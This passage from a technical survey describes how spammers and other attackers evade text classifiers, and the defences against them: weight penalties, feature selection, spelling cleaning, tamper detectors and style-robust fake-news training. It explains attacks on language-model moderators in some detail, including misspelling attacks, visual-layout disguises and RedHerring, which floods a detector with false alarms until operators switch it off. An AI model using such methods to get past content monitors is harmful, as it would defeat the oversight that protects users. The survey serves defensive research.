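| Infinity-norm | $\max_j \lvert w_j\rvert$ | changes a few features as much as necessary | many are close to a common maximum |

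The pairing follows from how much damage each attacker can do. If the attacker's changes can total at most $c$, the most damaging choice is to change only the feature with the largest weight, which lowers the score by $c \times \max_j|w_j|$. If the attacker can instead shift every feature by up to $c$, the score can fall by $c \times \sum_j|w_j|$. Penalising either quantity limits the damage the corresponding attacker can do. Demontis and colleagues rely on a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, which shows that, under mild conditions, training an SVM against worst-case changes of one kind is equivalent to ordinary training with the matching penalty.

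Spammers want to change as few words as possible, so the infinity-norm is the natural choice for text. Suppose four words always appear together in spam. A filter can give one of them a weight of 2 and ignore the others, or give each a weight of 0.5. Both give the same score and the same 1-norm penalty, but the infinity-norm penalties are 2 and 0.5, so training with the infinity-norm spreads the weight evenly. Disguising one word then removes a quarter of the evidence instead of all of it.

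Demontis and colleagues tested this on the TREC 2007 emails. They used the 200 most informative words as features and trained on only 500 messages at a time. Their attacker knew every weight and could add or remove words freely. They measured how well each filter separated spam from legitimate mail at false positive rates up to 10%. The infinity-norm filter's performance fell most slowly as the attacker changed more words.

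This filter has to keep nearly all its features, however, which matters on a phone or an embedded device. The 1-norm produces a sparse filter, one with many zero weights, but concentrates the evidence. Demontis and colleagues propose mixing the two:

$$(1-\rho)\,\lVert w\rVert_1 + \rho\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty$$

Raising $\rho$ towards 1 buys security at the expense of sparsity. In their tests the mixture gave reasonable security with many fewer active features.

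Spreading weight evenly can also make a filter less accurate on ordinary mail. "Pills" is strong evidence of spam, and a filter that may not rely on it has to use weaker words that also occur in legitimate messages. Accuracy falls most on short messages. If the toy filter capped every weight at 0.5 and kept its threshold of 2, it could not block a message with fewer than four suspicious words.

Demontis and colleagues included this trade-off in their tuning. They measured evenness as the average absolute weight divided by the largest one, which gives 0.71 for the toy filter and 1 when all the weights are the same size. They chose settings that maximised accuracy (measured as the area under a curve, with a maximum of 1) plus 0.2 times evenness plus 0.1 times the share of zero weights. A gain of 0.1 in evenness could therefore make up for a loss of 0.02 in accuracy. They applied this rule to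 all the filters, so the ordinary SVM in the comparison probably also had more even weights than usual.

*Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) also reports that the right penalty drastically improves linear filters. For nonlinear SVMs, security depended on the kernel, the function that measures how similar two messages are, and improved when the boundary enclosed legitimate mail more tightly. A spammer then has to make a message resemble legitimate mail, not just differ from earlier spam.

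### Choosing words by how hard they make evasion

Evenness is only a proxy for how hard a filter is to evade, and it can be a poor one. If the toy filter used only the words "cheap", "pills" and "click" and gave each a weight of 1.5, its weights would be perfectly even, but disguising two words would still be enough to evade it. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between evenness and hardness of evasion across 200 linear filters, each trained on a different set of 200 messages. They suggest this is because evenness does not account for which words appear in messages.

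They therefore measure hardness directly, by simulating attacks, and use it to decide which words the filter should include. Designers often cut a vocabulary of many thousands of words to a few hundred to save computing time, usually keeping the words that give the best accuracy on ordinary mail. This can leave accuracy intact but make the filter much easier to evade, since the attacker has fewer words to deal with.

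Zhang and colleagues choose a set of $m$ features, $\theta$, that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta)$$

where $G$ is accuracy without an attack, $S$ is the hardness of evasion, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for it. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they build one up a word at a time. For each word not yet in the set, the program trains a filter that includes it, estimates accuracy on messages held out of training, and simulates an attack on the spam to find the average number of changes needed. It then adds the word with the best combined result and repeats the process until the set has $m$ words. (A reverse version starts with every word and removes them one by one.)

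Choosing 100 words out of 500 in this way requires evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, each several times. Zhang and colleagues point out that operators usually choose features offline, so the extra time may be acceptable.

They also tested their method on TREC 2007, choosing subsets of up to 499 words from the 500 most informative. They set $\lambda$ so that the share of spam caught without an attack would fall by no more than 1%, and compared filters at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker could change up to 20 words per message.

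One version of the attacker knew the filter completely. Another knew which words the filter used but had to attack a surrogate trained on 500 messages. The real filter may still catch a message that barely passes the surrogate, so this attacker made every change it was allowed to lower the surrogate's score as far as possible.

Without an attack, the new method and ordinary feature selection performed about equally well. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam in both cases, at every subset size tested. But with up to 20 changes, an attacker using only the surrogate could still get past the classifier almost every time, and the recovered share was close to zero. The defence therefore raises the number of changes needed but doesn't make evasion impossible.

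The test was adaptive in one important sense, since the attacker optimised each message against the defended filter. However, the attack altered lists of features, and nobody checked whether the resulting emails would still make sense. It also counted removing "pills" as one change, whether the sender mangled the word or replaced it with a synonym.

### The problem of substitutes

Li and Vorobeychik argued in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that this last point undermines small feature sets in general. Cross-substitution means replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" with "cash". Counting changed words would treat this swap as two changes, one word removed and one added. Their cost model gives it zero cost because the message still does what the sender wants.

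Substitution works especially well against a filter with a small vocabulary. "Low-cost tablets click" scores 1.0 in the toy filter because the filter has no weights for the first two words. If it had also learned weights of +1.3 for "low-cost" and +1.6 for "tablets" from earlier spam, the message would score 3.9. Feature selection drops near-duplicates that add little accuracy, so it removes the words that would have caught the substitution.

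Li and Vorobeychik tested the argument on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, using naive Bayes, linear and nonlinear SVMs, and neural networks. For the Enron emails, they tried between 5 and 1,000 features, choosing those whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Without an attacker, the error rate stopped improving at a certain number of features, but the best number was generally higher when there was an attacker. Evasion could account for most of the remaining errors when much of the mail was malicious.

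In these tests, a word's substitutes differed from it by at most two letters; allowing three or four made the attack stronger. The experiments therefore measure the effect of misspellings and similar-looking words more than that of true synonyms, and the argument about synonyms relies on examples.

Their simplest remedy is to treat each group of substitutes as one feature, which is present if any member of the group is present. "Pills", "p1lls" and "tablets" would then share a single weight, so switching between them would not change the score. On the Enron emails, an SVM with grouped features often did much better than two earlier methods designed for adversarial classification. It did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection, although even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate there.

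Grouping works only if somebody knows the substitutes beforehand. A sender who finds a word outside the group gains as much as they would have without grouping. Large groups are also likely to cause false positives. If "tablet" is grouped with "pill", for example, a message about tablet computers would count as evidence of pills. Grouping also leaves fewer separate features, so one successful substitution can remove more evidence than it would from a filter with many overlapping words.

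### Training against a simulated spammer

Li and Vorobeychik's more general method makes the spammer's reply part of the training problem. The defender chooses weights first, and each spammer then picks the cheapest altered message that gets through, or keeps the original if every alternative costs too much. Training minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{legitimate}} \ell(-w\cdot x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{spam}} \ell\bigl(w\cdot F(x;w)\bigr) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

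where $F(x;w)$ is the message the spammer would send in reply to the weights $w$, and $\ell$ is an error that shrinks as its argument grows. The share $\alpha$ balances wrongly blocked mail against missed spam. The 1-norm penalty favours a small vocabulary, but the spam term makes the filter keep extra words when dropping them would help the attacker.

The problem is hard because $F$ changes whenever the weights do. Li and Vorobeychik write it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which altered message each spammer chooses. To keep the problem manageable, they represent the spam by 100 typical messages and start with only a few possible attacks. They solve for the weights, add the best attacks on those weights to the list, and repeat until no new attacks appear.

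This method had lower error rates than an ordinary SVM, grouped features and the two earlier adversarial methods on all three collections. As they gave the attacker more attempts, the trained filter used more features, which is consistent with their objection to small feature sets. But the attackers in the main comparison were weak. They could submit only 5 or 10 queries, each representing a batch of emails, whereas Lowd and Meek's searches took thousands of test messages.

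*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) repeated the comparison with attackers who knew the whole filter and were limited only in how much they could change a message. The method again beat the alternatives, including an SVM with the infinity-norm penalty. One likely reason is that the theorem behind that penalty allows for worst-case changes to legitimate mail as well as spam, while the simulated spammers alter only spam. However, the exact method could handle only dozens of features, too few for a real filter.

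They therefore developed a retraining loop that works with any learning method. The program trains a filter, computes the best evasion for each spam message, adds the new evasions to the training data as spam and trains again. It stops when the simulated attacker produces no new evasions, usually after 5 to 20 rounds, whereas Lowd and Meek retrained only once.

When the loop stops, the training data contain the simulated attacker's best replies to the final filter. The filter's training loss includes the loss from those replies, so it is an upper limit on the loss that this attacker could cause with the original training messages. Li and Vorobeychik found that the loop performed nearly as well as the exact method, handled thousands of features and did not appear to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail much.

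The guarantee covers the training messages and the simulated attacker. It doesn't cover a real spammer who finds an evasion that the simulation missed. The simulation can miss evasions because finding the one that takes the least effort is often too difficult to do exactly. Li and Vorobeychik reduce this risk by restarting the search from several random points. They also tested filters against attackers who behaved differently from the simulated one and found considerable robustness. Those tests varied the attacker's model but still treated messages as lists of binary features, so they provide little evidence about a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

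### When changes have different prices

Sparse weights are harmless against an attacker who can only add words, provided that no weight is negative. The success of Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative weights against padding is therefore consistent with the case for spreading weight. A filter whose only non-zero weight is a positive one for "pills" would be just as safe from insertion, but disguising that one word would defeat it. If the attacker can also disguise or replace words, the positive weights also need to be spread over many features.

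Prices make the relation between the two defences clearer. Suppose changing feature $i$ in the direction that lowers the score costs $a_i$. With a budget $B$, the attacker can lower the score by at most

$$B \times \max_i \frac{|w_i|}{a_i}$$

The defender should therefore even out the ratio of weight to the effort of changing a feature across all features. When all changes take the same effort, this reduces to the infinity-norm penalty. When adding words takes no effort, any negative weight lets the attacker lower the score freely, so no weight can be negative. When a feature can't be removed, its positive weight can safely be as large as the defender likes.

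If adding a word to the toy message takes 1 unit of effort and disguising one takes 3, the easiest evasion is to add "regards" and "meeting", for a total of 2. Disguising "pills" and "cheap" would take 6. This filter relies too heavily on its legitimate words, even though "pills" has the largest weight. Cross-substitution fits into the same calculation, since a positive word with a good synonym outside the vocabulary would also take little effort to replace.

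The direction of an attacker's changes matters for malicious PDF files, because adding objects is easy but removing them may break the file. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only additions, their selection loop mostly kept features with higher values in malicious files, values the attacker could not reduce. It usually outperformed ordinary feature selection, although many of the differences were not statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge. In Demontis and colleagues' PDF test, the classifier trained with the mixed penalty was more secure than a standard SVM, even though its weights were less even. Their measure of evenness treated additions and removals alike, but the attacker could only add objects.

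Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, train decision trees to account for how much it costs an attacker to change each feature. They note that a spammer can buy a new domain name more cheaply than rent a new server. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, each checking whether a feature exceeds some value. For each candidate test, the training method finds the examples an attacker could afford to move across that value, and assumes that they end up on whichever side makes the test less useful. Tests on features that are expensive to change lose less of their usefulness under this assumption, so the trees tend to rely on those features.

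Chen and colleagues tried this on links posted by Twitter spammers, using features such as shared hosting and long chains of redirects. They trained 19 models with different assumptions about cost. The best model raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that for an ordinarily trained model, against an attacker with full knowledge who searched for the lowest-cost evasion. The features were non-text signals, so the result does not transfer directly to wording.

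The total depends on the defenders' estimates of how difficult each change is, however, and does not mean that spammers would pay 10.6 times as much money. Assuming that the attacker could make larger changes generally lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, without always making the model more robust. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend trying several cost models. A mail operator would face the same problem in estimating how hard it is for a spammer to swap "pills" for "tablets", and a language model that suggests good synonyms would make the old estimate too high.

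### From word lists to neural classifiers

None of these experiments used a pretrained language model. The neural networks in Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 tests took lists of features as input, so a designer could decide which words to include. A modern moderation model takes the whole text as input and has no single weight for "pills" that a penalty could limit. Penalising the largest weight inside the network might not stop one word from strongly affecting the score.

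Retraining against simulated attacks is the easiest of these ideas to adapt, because it needs a way to generate evasions but no list of word weights. Generating strong enough evasions is hard. With a fixed vocabulary, the defender's program can search over words to add or remove, and in small cases it can find the best evasion exactly. But a sender with a language model can also change the sentence order, tone and pretext, which leaves far too many versions to search exhaustively. The upper limit on the simulated attacker's success would then hold only for the rewrites the program found.

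## Cleaning disguised text and flagging signs of tampering

Spreading a filter's weight over more words forces a sender to disguise more of them, but each disguise still works. Cleaning undoes the disguises, for example by turning "pi11s" back into "pills", before the text reaches the classifier.

### Why a disguised word loses its weight

Before a classifier scores a message, a program called a tokenizer, or parser, cuts the text into units. The toy filter's tokenizer cuts at spaces, so "pi11s" is one unit that isn't on the word list and adds nothing to the score. Neural classifiers usually work with fragments of words. One might split "pi11s" into "pi", "11" and "s", none of which has much to do with medicine.

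Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, calls the parser the eyes of a spam filter and traces nearly every recent attack to a weakness in it. The rest of the filter learns from mail, but programmers write the parser's rules by hand, and every copy of the software uses the same rules. Spammers can therefore find a working disguise by trial and error and use it against everyone who runs that filter.

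His remedy is to have the filter learn where to split the text. For each character, it tracks how often the character appears in units that strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail, with a spam probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. It then uses the characters that appear least often in such units as separators. The resulting fragments look odd but can be useful. For example, "igh" occurred 105 times in spam and twice in legitimate mail, because it remained intact in "High", "|-|igh" and "H-IGH", while "s0r+C|ubs" occurred 12 times in spam and never in legitimate mail.

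Zdziarski gives examples but no error rates, so it is hard to judge how much the method helped. The examples do show that disguised spelling can be evidence against the sender, since an honest pharmacist has no reason to write "pi11s". A program that restores the normal spelling loses this evidence unless it also records that it made a change.

### From disguised sentence to score

Suppose a spammer sends "Chaep pi11s, ｃｌｉｃｋhere" to the toy filter, with "click" written in the wide letters meant for East Asian typesetting. The message contains none of the filter's five words, so it scores 0. The table shows the score after each cleaning step.

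| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chaep pi11s, ｃｌｉｃｋhere | 0 |
| Unicode normalisation | Chaep pi11s, clickhere | 0 |
| Look-alike mapping | Chaep pills, clickhere | 2.0 |
| Word splitting | Chaep pills, click here | 3.0 |
| Spelling correction | Cheap pills, click here | 4.5 |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several versions of many letters. Normalisation replaces wide, circled or superscript letters with ordinary ones. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, because that is a different letter that looks the same. Look-alike mapping uses a table to replace such letters, and can also turn digits into the letters they resemble. The splitting step divides run-together words according to how common the possible parts are, and a similar routine can rejoin "p i l l s". The spelling corrector replaces each unknown word with a dictionary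 word within a few edits, where an edit adds, removes or changes one character.

The order of the cleaning steps matters. Many cleaning programs delete digits early, which would turn "pi11s" into "pis", a string closer to "pins" than to "pills". A word splitter that handles only ordinary letters would also fail on "ｃｌｉｃｋhere" unless normalisation came first.

### A test on phishing emails

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues measured how much spelling correction and word splitting help. They trained filters on 96,000 legitimate and 24,000 phishing emails, then tested them on 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails, mostly from later years. All the legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron between 1997 and 2002, before any of the phishing emails, so the filters may partly have learned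 to recognise a company and a period.

Half of the filters used basic cleaning, which puts the text in lower case and removes numbers, special characters and very common words. The other half also used a spelling corrector limited to two edits per word, followed by a word splitter. The most accurate filters represented an email by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which each word occurs. These filters ignored any word that was not in their training data, so a disguised word was left out of the average.

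The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on 498 phishing emails. All four altered characters without substituting synonyms. DeepWordBug adds, deletes, swaps or replaces characters in the words that affect the classifier most, with up to 30 edits per email. The Pruthi attack imitates typing errors, at most one per word. TextBugger also uses look-alike characters and checks that the text stays close in meaning to the original. The researchers' own attack combines look-alikes with other edits, up to 16 in total.

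Without an attack, the best filter with basic cleaning caught 92% of these emails, and the best with full cleaning caught 87%. DeepWordBug reduced these rates to 29% and 5%. Kulal and colleagues then cleaned the emails that had evaded each classifier and classified them again. The table's last two columns give the share of all 498 emails caught in the end, assuming that emails that never evaded the classifier would still be caught after cleaning.

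| Attack | Evading emails caught again, basic | Evading emails caught again, full | All emails caught, basic | All emails caught, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58 of 318 (18%) | 366 of 412 (89%) | 40% | 78% |
| Pruthi | 2 of 28 (7%) | 27 of 51 (53%) | 87% | 83% |
| TextBugger | 115 of 277 (42%) | 257 of 408 (63%) | 60% | 57% |
| Their own | 61 of 276 (22%) | 340 of 382 (89%) | 49% | 79% |

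The percentages for evading emails are close to the recovered share, except that the false positive rate isn't fixed, and full cleaning is far better by that measure. Over the whole sample, full cleaning did much better against two attacks and slightly worse against the other two. The filter trained on fully cleaned text was easier to fool before the second cleaning, perhaps because it had seen few misspellings in training. TextBugger also altered 54% of the words in each email, compared with 18% for DeepWordBug, so the corrector had more chances to make mistakes.

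The paper's best result against the Pruthi attack, 87% with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), is probably a copying error. Every figure for that filter against Pruthi is identical to its figure against DeepWordBug, including the average number of queries.

The more serious limitation is that the attack program chose its edits using the classifier's output, without access to the corrector's. It therefore produced many spellings like "acc0unt" and "l1nk", which are easy to repair. An attacker who tested edits on the complete pipeline would keep only those that the corrector failed to reverse. For example, they could make three changes to a long word, which a corrector limited to two edits could not undo. The 89% is therefore an upper bound on what cleaning would recover against an adaptive attacker.

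On ordinary mail, full cleaning improved all five filters based on word frequencies, but not the best filter overall. With cleaning, that filter caught 93% of phishing instead of 90%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the reported precision and recall, rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%.

### Encoders that tolerate misspelling

A spelling corrector has to choose one word, and if it chooses the wrong one, the evidence is lost. An encoder can avoid that choice by turning a misspelled word into numbers close to those for the correctly spelled word, so the classifier treats "pi11s" much like "pills".

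*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder of this kind developed at Google. It reads a word character by character, and a small neural network converts the result into 256 numbers. The network learns from pairs of words to place altered versions of a word near each other and different words further apart. TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system* quotes Google's list of alterations the encoder is meant to withstand, including typing errors, look-alike characters and digits used as letters. The encoder also works in more than 100 languages without separate cleaning.

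Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) reports that replacing the previous encoder in Gmail's spam classifier improved spam detection by 38%, cut the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the model's time on Google's AI chips by 83%. These are the company's own figures. If 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old version must have caught less than 73% of the spam in the comparison. Google may therefore have measured only the harder spam, such as messages that earlier checks had let through. Some of the gain could also come from better handling of other languages rather than resistance to disguise. Still, the trial ran on real mail for about a year, and spammers could change their tactics during it, unlike in a static test.

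### Rewriting the message before classification

A language model can do the cleaning instead. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, an early text-generating model, to undo an attacker's changes, and called the result ATINTER. They ran a synonym attack on the training texts, saved every intermediate version, and taught the model to turn each one back into the original. They also trained it on unaltered texts paired with themselves so that it would learn to leave ordinary writing alone.

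The rewriter did little harm to ordinary text. It lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy in labelling short film reviews positive or negative from 92.4% to 92.0%. But the DeepWordBug attack still succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 81% without the rewriter, a recovered share of only about 8%. The rewriter was more effective against the synonym attack it was trained on, with a recovered share of about 20% on film reviews and 67% on news articles.

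These results are worse than the 89% for spelling correction, but the attacker here was in a much stronger position. The attack program could query the defended system without limit and keep any edits that survived the rewriting. Because the tasks and classifiers also differed, the gap doesn't measure the effect of the attacker's adaptation alone, but it is a reason to distrust the 89% figure.

Larger rewriters worked better. Averaged over five attacks on the film reviews, the classifier withstood about 20% of attempts without a rewriter, 22% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 46% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The standard version, with 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds per text, a delay that could matter to a service handling millions of messages. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the rewriter itself. They expect this to be difficult because the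 attacker never sees its output scores, but they did not test it.

Some newer moderation systems may need less help with misspelling. Yang and colleagues tried DeepWordBug on 13 of them and found evasion rates from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62% for the smaller version of ShieldGemma, both Google models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 9%. The misspellings may not account for all of these evasions. A larger version of ShieldGemma had an evasion rate of 38%, but in another of their tests it missed between 25% and 55% of unaltered harmful phrases, depending on the category.

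### Harmless oddities and coined words

Plenty of legitimate writing contains words that aren't in a dictionary. Spelling correction could change "pils", a type of beer, to "pills" in a brewery's email, and the toy filter would then raise the email's score from 0 to 2.0 and block it. Surnames, product codes and dialect carry the same risk. Look-alike tables can also damage legitimate text. Turning every "1" into "l" would ruin dates and order numbers, so a program should change digits only inside words. Even then it would damage names like "G1 Therapeutics". Replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble Russian, so the program should replace them only in words that mix alphabets.

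Coined words are harder still, because they have no correct spelling to restore. Some people on social platforms write "unalive" for "kill" to avoid moderation. A corrector that allows two edits could delete the first two letters and produce "alive", which reverses the meaning. If the corrector leaves the word alone, the classifier can at least learn from labelled examples that it often refers to killing, much as Zdziarski's filter learned odd fragments. The sender can coin another word before the classifier learns the first, but the new word is useful only once readers understand it.

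### Disguises that rely on eyesight

Cleaning also depends on there being something in the characters to repair. In the attack that Yang and colleagues studied, the harmful words can be intact but placed among harmless text, with layout or emphasis helping the reader pick them out. A moderation system that receives only the sequence of characters loses most of those cues. The spam described by Zhou and colleagues, in which a mortgage offer ran down the middle of a page, relied on a similar difference between what a person sees and what the software processes.

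With up to three tries per message, detection fell below 1% across the 13 systems, while more than 86% of readers still recognised the harmful content. Even with a single try, no system in the main comparison caught more than 17% of the messages in any category of harm, and changing the threshold helped little.

The readers knew the study was about harmful language and were looking for it, so people scrolling past would probably notice less. In control surveys with only harmless text, though, participants wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. The attack works partly like good-word padding, since mixing harmful words into harmless ones was enough to get about 70% of one collection past Google's Perspective API. A defender could classify a picture of the message as it appears on screen, but that takes more computing power, and the picture would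 have to match what each recipient's device displays.

### Looking for signs of tampering

A program can flag a text as suspicious instead of repairing it. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) considers a website where a classifier rejects some posts immediately and a tamper detector checks the rest. If the detector flags a post, a human moderator examines it along with both programs' verdicts.

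He tested three detectors, all of which change the text slightly and observe how the classifier responds:

- WDR removes one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. Removing a word that an attacker planted tends to weaken the wrong verdict, and a second classifier learns to recognise the resulting pattern.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms. It raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its verdict falls by more than 0.05, on the theory that attackers favour words the classifier seldom met in training.
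- UAPAD adds a small, fixed disturbance to the numbers that represent the text and raises an alarm if the verdict changes. It relies on the fact that altered texts often lie just across the classifier's boundary.

The detectors were right between 56% and 94% of the time on collections of news and film reviews in which a synonym attack had altered half of the texts. Those tests included no spam or disguised spellings, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch "pi11s".

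### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also try to make the detector useless. Rusert's RedHerring program finds the words that matter most to the classifier and uses a language model to suggest words to insert beside them. It looks for insertions that trigger the detector while the classifier still labels the text correctly. In one film review, changing "largely without stickiness" to "largely without any stickiness" was enough to do this. The attacker must be able to query both the detector and the classifier and see their confidence scores, which a well-run website might not allow.

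Detector accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection. The average fall was 62 points for FGWS and 39 for each of the other two. The classifiers themselves became slightly more accurate, because the program rejected any insertion that led to a wrong verdict. Rusert counts every alarm on these texts as an error, although someone did tamper with them. This makes sense from a moderator's point of view, since the classifier's verdicts needed no correction.

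On the news articles, FGWS wrongly flagged about 17% of unaltered texts and 65% of those altered by RedHerring, so moderators would have nearly four times as many false alarms to check for the same number of articles. A spammer could send harmless messages designed to trigger the detector until the operator got tired of the false alarms and switched it off, then go back to sending disguised spam.

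Rusert showed three reviewers 40 texts of each kind, together with the verdicts of the classifier and the detector. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from the ordinary synonym attack and 41% of RedHerring texts, so reviewers would overrule it on most RedHerring texts. Human review is an unreliable check even without RedHerring, because the majority also disagreed with the detector on a third of the ordinary attacks, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was only fair. The study did not test whether moderators who deal with false alarms for weeks begin to ignore real ones.

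Rusert proposes dismissing an alarm when the classifier is very confident. Attacks on a classifier usually make it less certain, whereas RedHerring is designed not to disturb it. With a cut-off of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on the altered news articles rose from 35% to 83%, while the share of ordinary attacks it detected fell from 97% to 89%. However, a spammer could evade the detector by editing a message until the classifier is more than 90% confident that it is legitimate. Rusert tested the rule only on texts that were not designed to get around it.

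He did run a fresh attack after retraining WDR on RedHerring texts. On one collection of film reviews, the detector was right on 3% to 11% of the altered texts before retraining, depending on the classifier it protected, and on 12% to 16% afterwards.

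## Shifting weight from writing style to what the text claims

Cleaning cannot help when a sender rewrites the whole message, because the new version has no odd spellings to repair. "Your repeat order is ready at a third of the usual price" is ordinary English, but it makes much the same offer as "cheap pills click", and a classifier that recognised the offer would catch both. The argument for relying on content features is that a sender can freely change a message's style but must keep its claim, offer or request for it to serve its purpose.

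Most experiments on this idea use fake news, where detectors rely heavily on style and the same false claim can be written in almost any tone.

### Why detectors learn style

A detector trained on labelled articles learns whatever separates the fake ones from the real ones, and it cannot check facts. Unreliable outlets tend to write in a more sensational tone than reputable ones, so tone separates them well. If "shocking" appears in 20% of the fake articles and 2% of the real ones, a naive Bayes filter gives it a weight of about +2.3, although the word has no bearing on whether the story is true.

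Such a detector may recognise a kind of outlet more than it recognises falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) recalls a 2018 experiment by Potthast and colleagues in which style features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 score of 0.78, but fake from real news with only 0.46. (F1 combines the share of target articles that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most of the experiments below average it over the real and fake classes and multiply by 100, so a perfect detector scores 100 and a coin toss about 50.)

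Popular test collections can hide the problem. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) ran GPT-4o on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2015 and 2024. Without searching for evidence, the model did better on recent claims, even those made after its training data ended. A much smaller model showed the same trend. They concluded that recent false claims are more sensational and easier to spot without knowing the facts. The trend remained after the claims were paraphrased, so part of it must come from what people claimed and not only from how they worded it.

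A language model can rewrite an article in the style of CNN. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) puts the cost at cents per article.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, then tested 13 detectors on the results. Every detector performed worse than on the originals. The largest drop in F1 was 38 points, for the language model LLaMA2-13B on LUN, a collection of satire, hoaxes, propaganda and reliable news. On the same collection, RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned to detect fake news, fell from 82 to 52, little better than guessing.

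### Training on restyled copies

Their defence, SheepDog, is meant to stop the classifier from learning to rely on style. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in four tones. Two imitate reliable sources ("objective and professional" and "neutral") and two imitate unreliable ones ("emotionally triggering" and "sensational"). The training program picks one version of each kind at random and processes both with the original.

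Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{news}}$, is the ordinary penalty for labelling the original article wrongly. The second penalises disagreement between the original and its copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D(\tilde y_R, \tilde y) + D(\tilde y_F, \tilde y)\bigr]$$

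Here $\tilde y$ is the prediction for the original, $\tilde y_R$ and $\tilde y_F$ are the predictions for the reliable-sounding and unreliable-sounding copies, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the detector gives the original a 90% chance of being fake. Taking the original as the reference, the divergence is about 0.55 if the reliable-sounding copy gets 40%, but only about 0.01 if it gets 85%. A detector that relies on sensational wording incurs a large penalty on nearly every fake article, and the easiest way to reduce it is to give that wording less weight.

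The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$, is meant to direct the detector towards content. GPT-3.5 labels each fake training article by which of four faults it has: a lack of credible sources, inconsistency with reputable sources, false or misleading information, or biased opinion. The detector is trained to predict these labels as well as the verdict. Real articles count as having none.

The next table compares SheepDog with the RoBERTa model it builds on. The other two collections are PolitiFact, which covers political news, and GossipCop, which covers celebrities.

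| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 76.17 | 88.39 | 80.99 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 71.00 | 75.75 | 74.45 |
| LUN | 82.12 | 52.47 | 93.04 | 85.63 |

On PolitiFact, SheepDog recovered 4.82 of the 11.23 F1 points that RoBERTa had lost, or about 43%. This figure is only analogous to the recovered share, because F1 combines missed fakes with false alarms. The PolitiFact test set has 90 articles, so 4.82 points corresponds to four or five of them, although Wu and colleagues averaged each result over ten training runs. On the other two collections, the same calculation gives more than 100%, because SheepDog did better on restyled articles than RoBERTa did on the originals.

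Wu and colleagues attribute the big improvement on LUN to its training and test articles coming from different publishers, so learning the training publishers' house style doesn't help a detector on the test articles. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe splitting LUN at random, which would normally put articles from the same publisher in both sets. If the split was random, their explanation for the improvement on unaltered articles would need to be re-examined.

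### What the copies and the content labels each contribute

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of SheepDog without the restyled copies and without the content labels. These are their F1 scores on restyled articles.

| Training method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (RoBERTa) | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| Content labels only | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
| Restyled copies only | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
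| Both | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the copies. On LUN, they account for 32.4 of the 33.2 points, and the content labels alone add 0.8. On GossipCop, the content labels add nothing alone but add 0.7 points when combined with the copies.

Wu and colleagues describe SheepDog as a detector that puts content before style, but the experiment is better evidence that it disregards style than that it relies on content. Training a detector to give the same verdict on rewritten copies of an article teaches it what to ignore, but doesn't determine what it uses instead. It could use anything that survives rewriting, such as the names of politicians or celebrities who appear often in the fake training articles. The content labels were supposed to prevent this, but the detector has no sources to consult, so it can learn which articles GPT-3.5 would label inconsistent with reputable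 reporting without being able to check whether they are.

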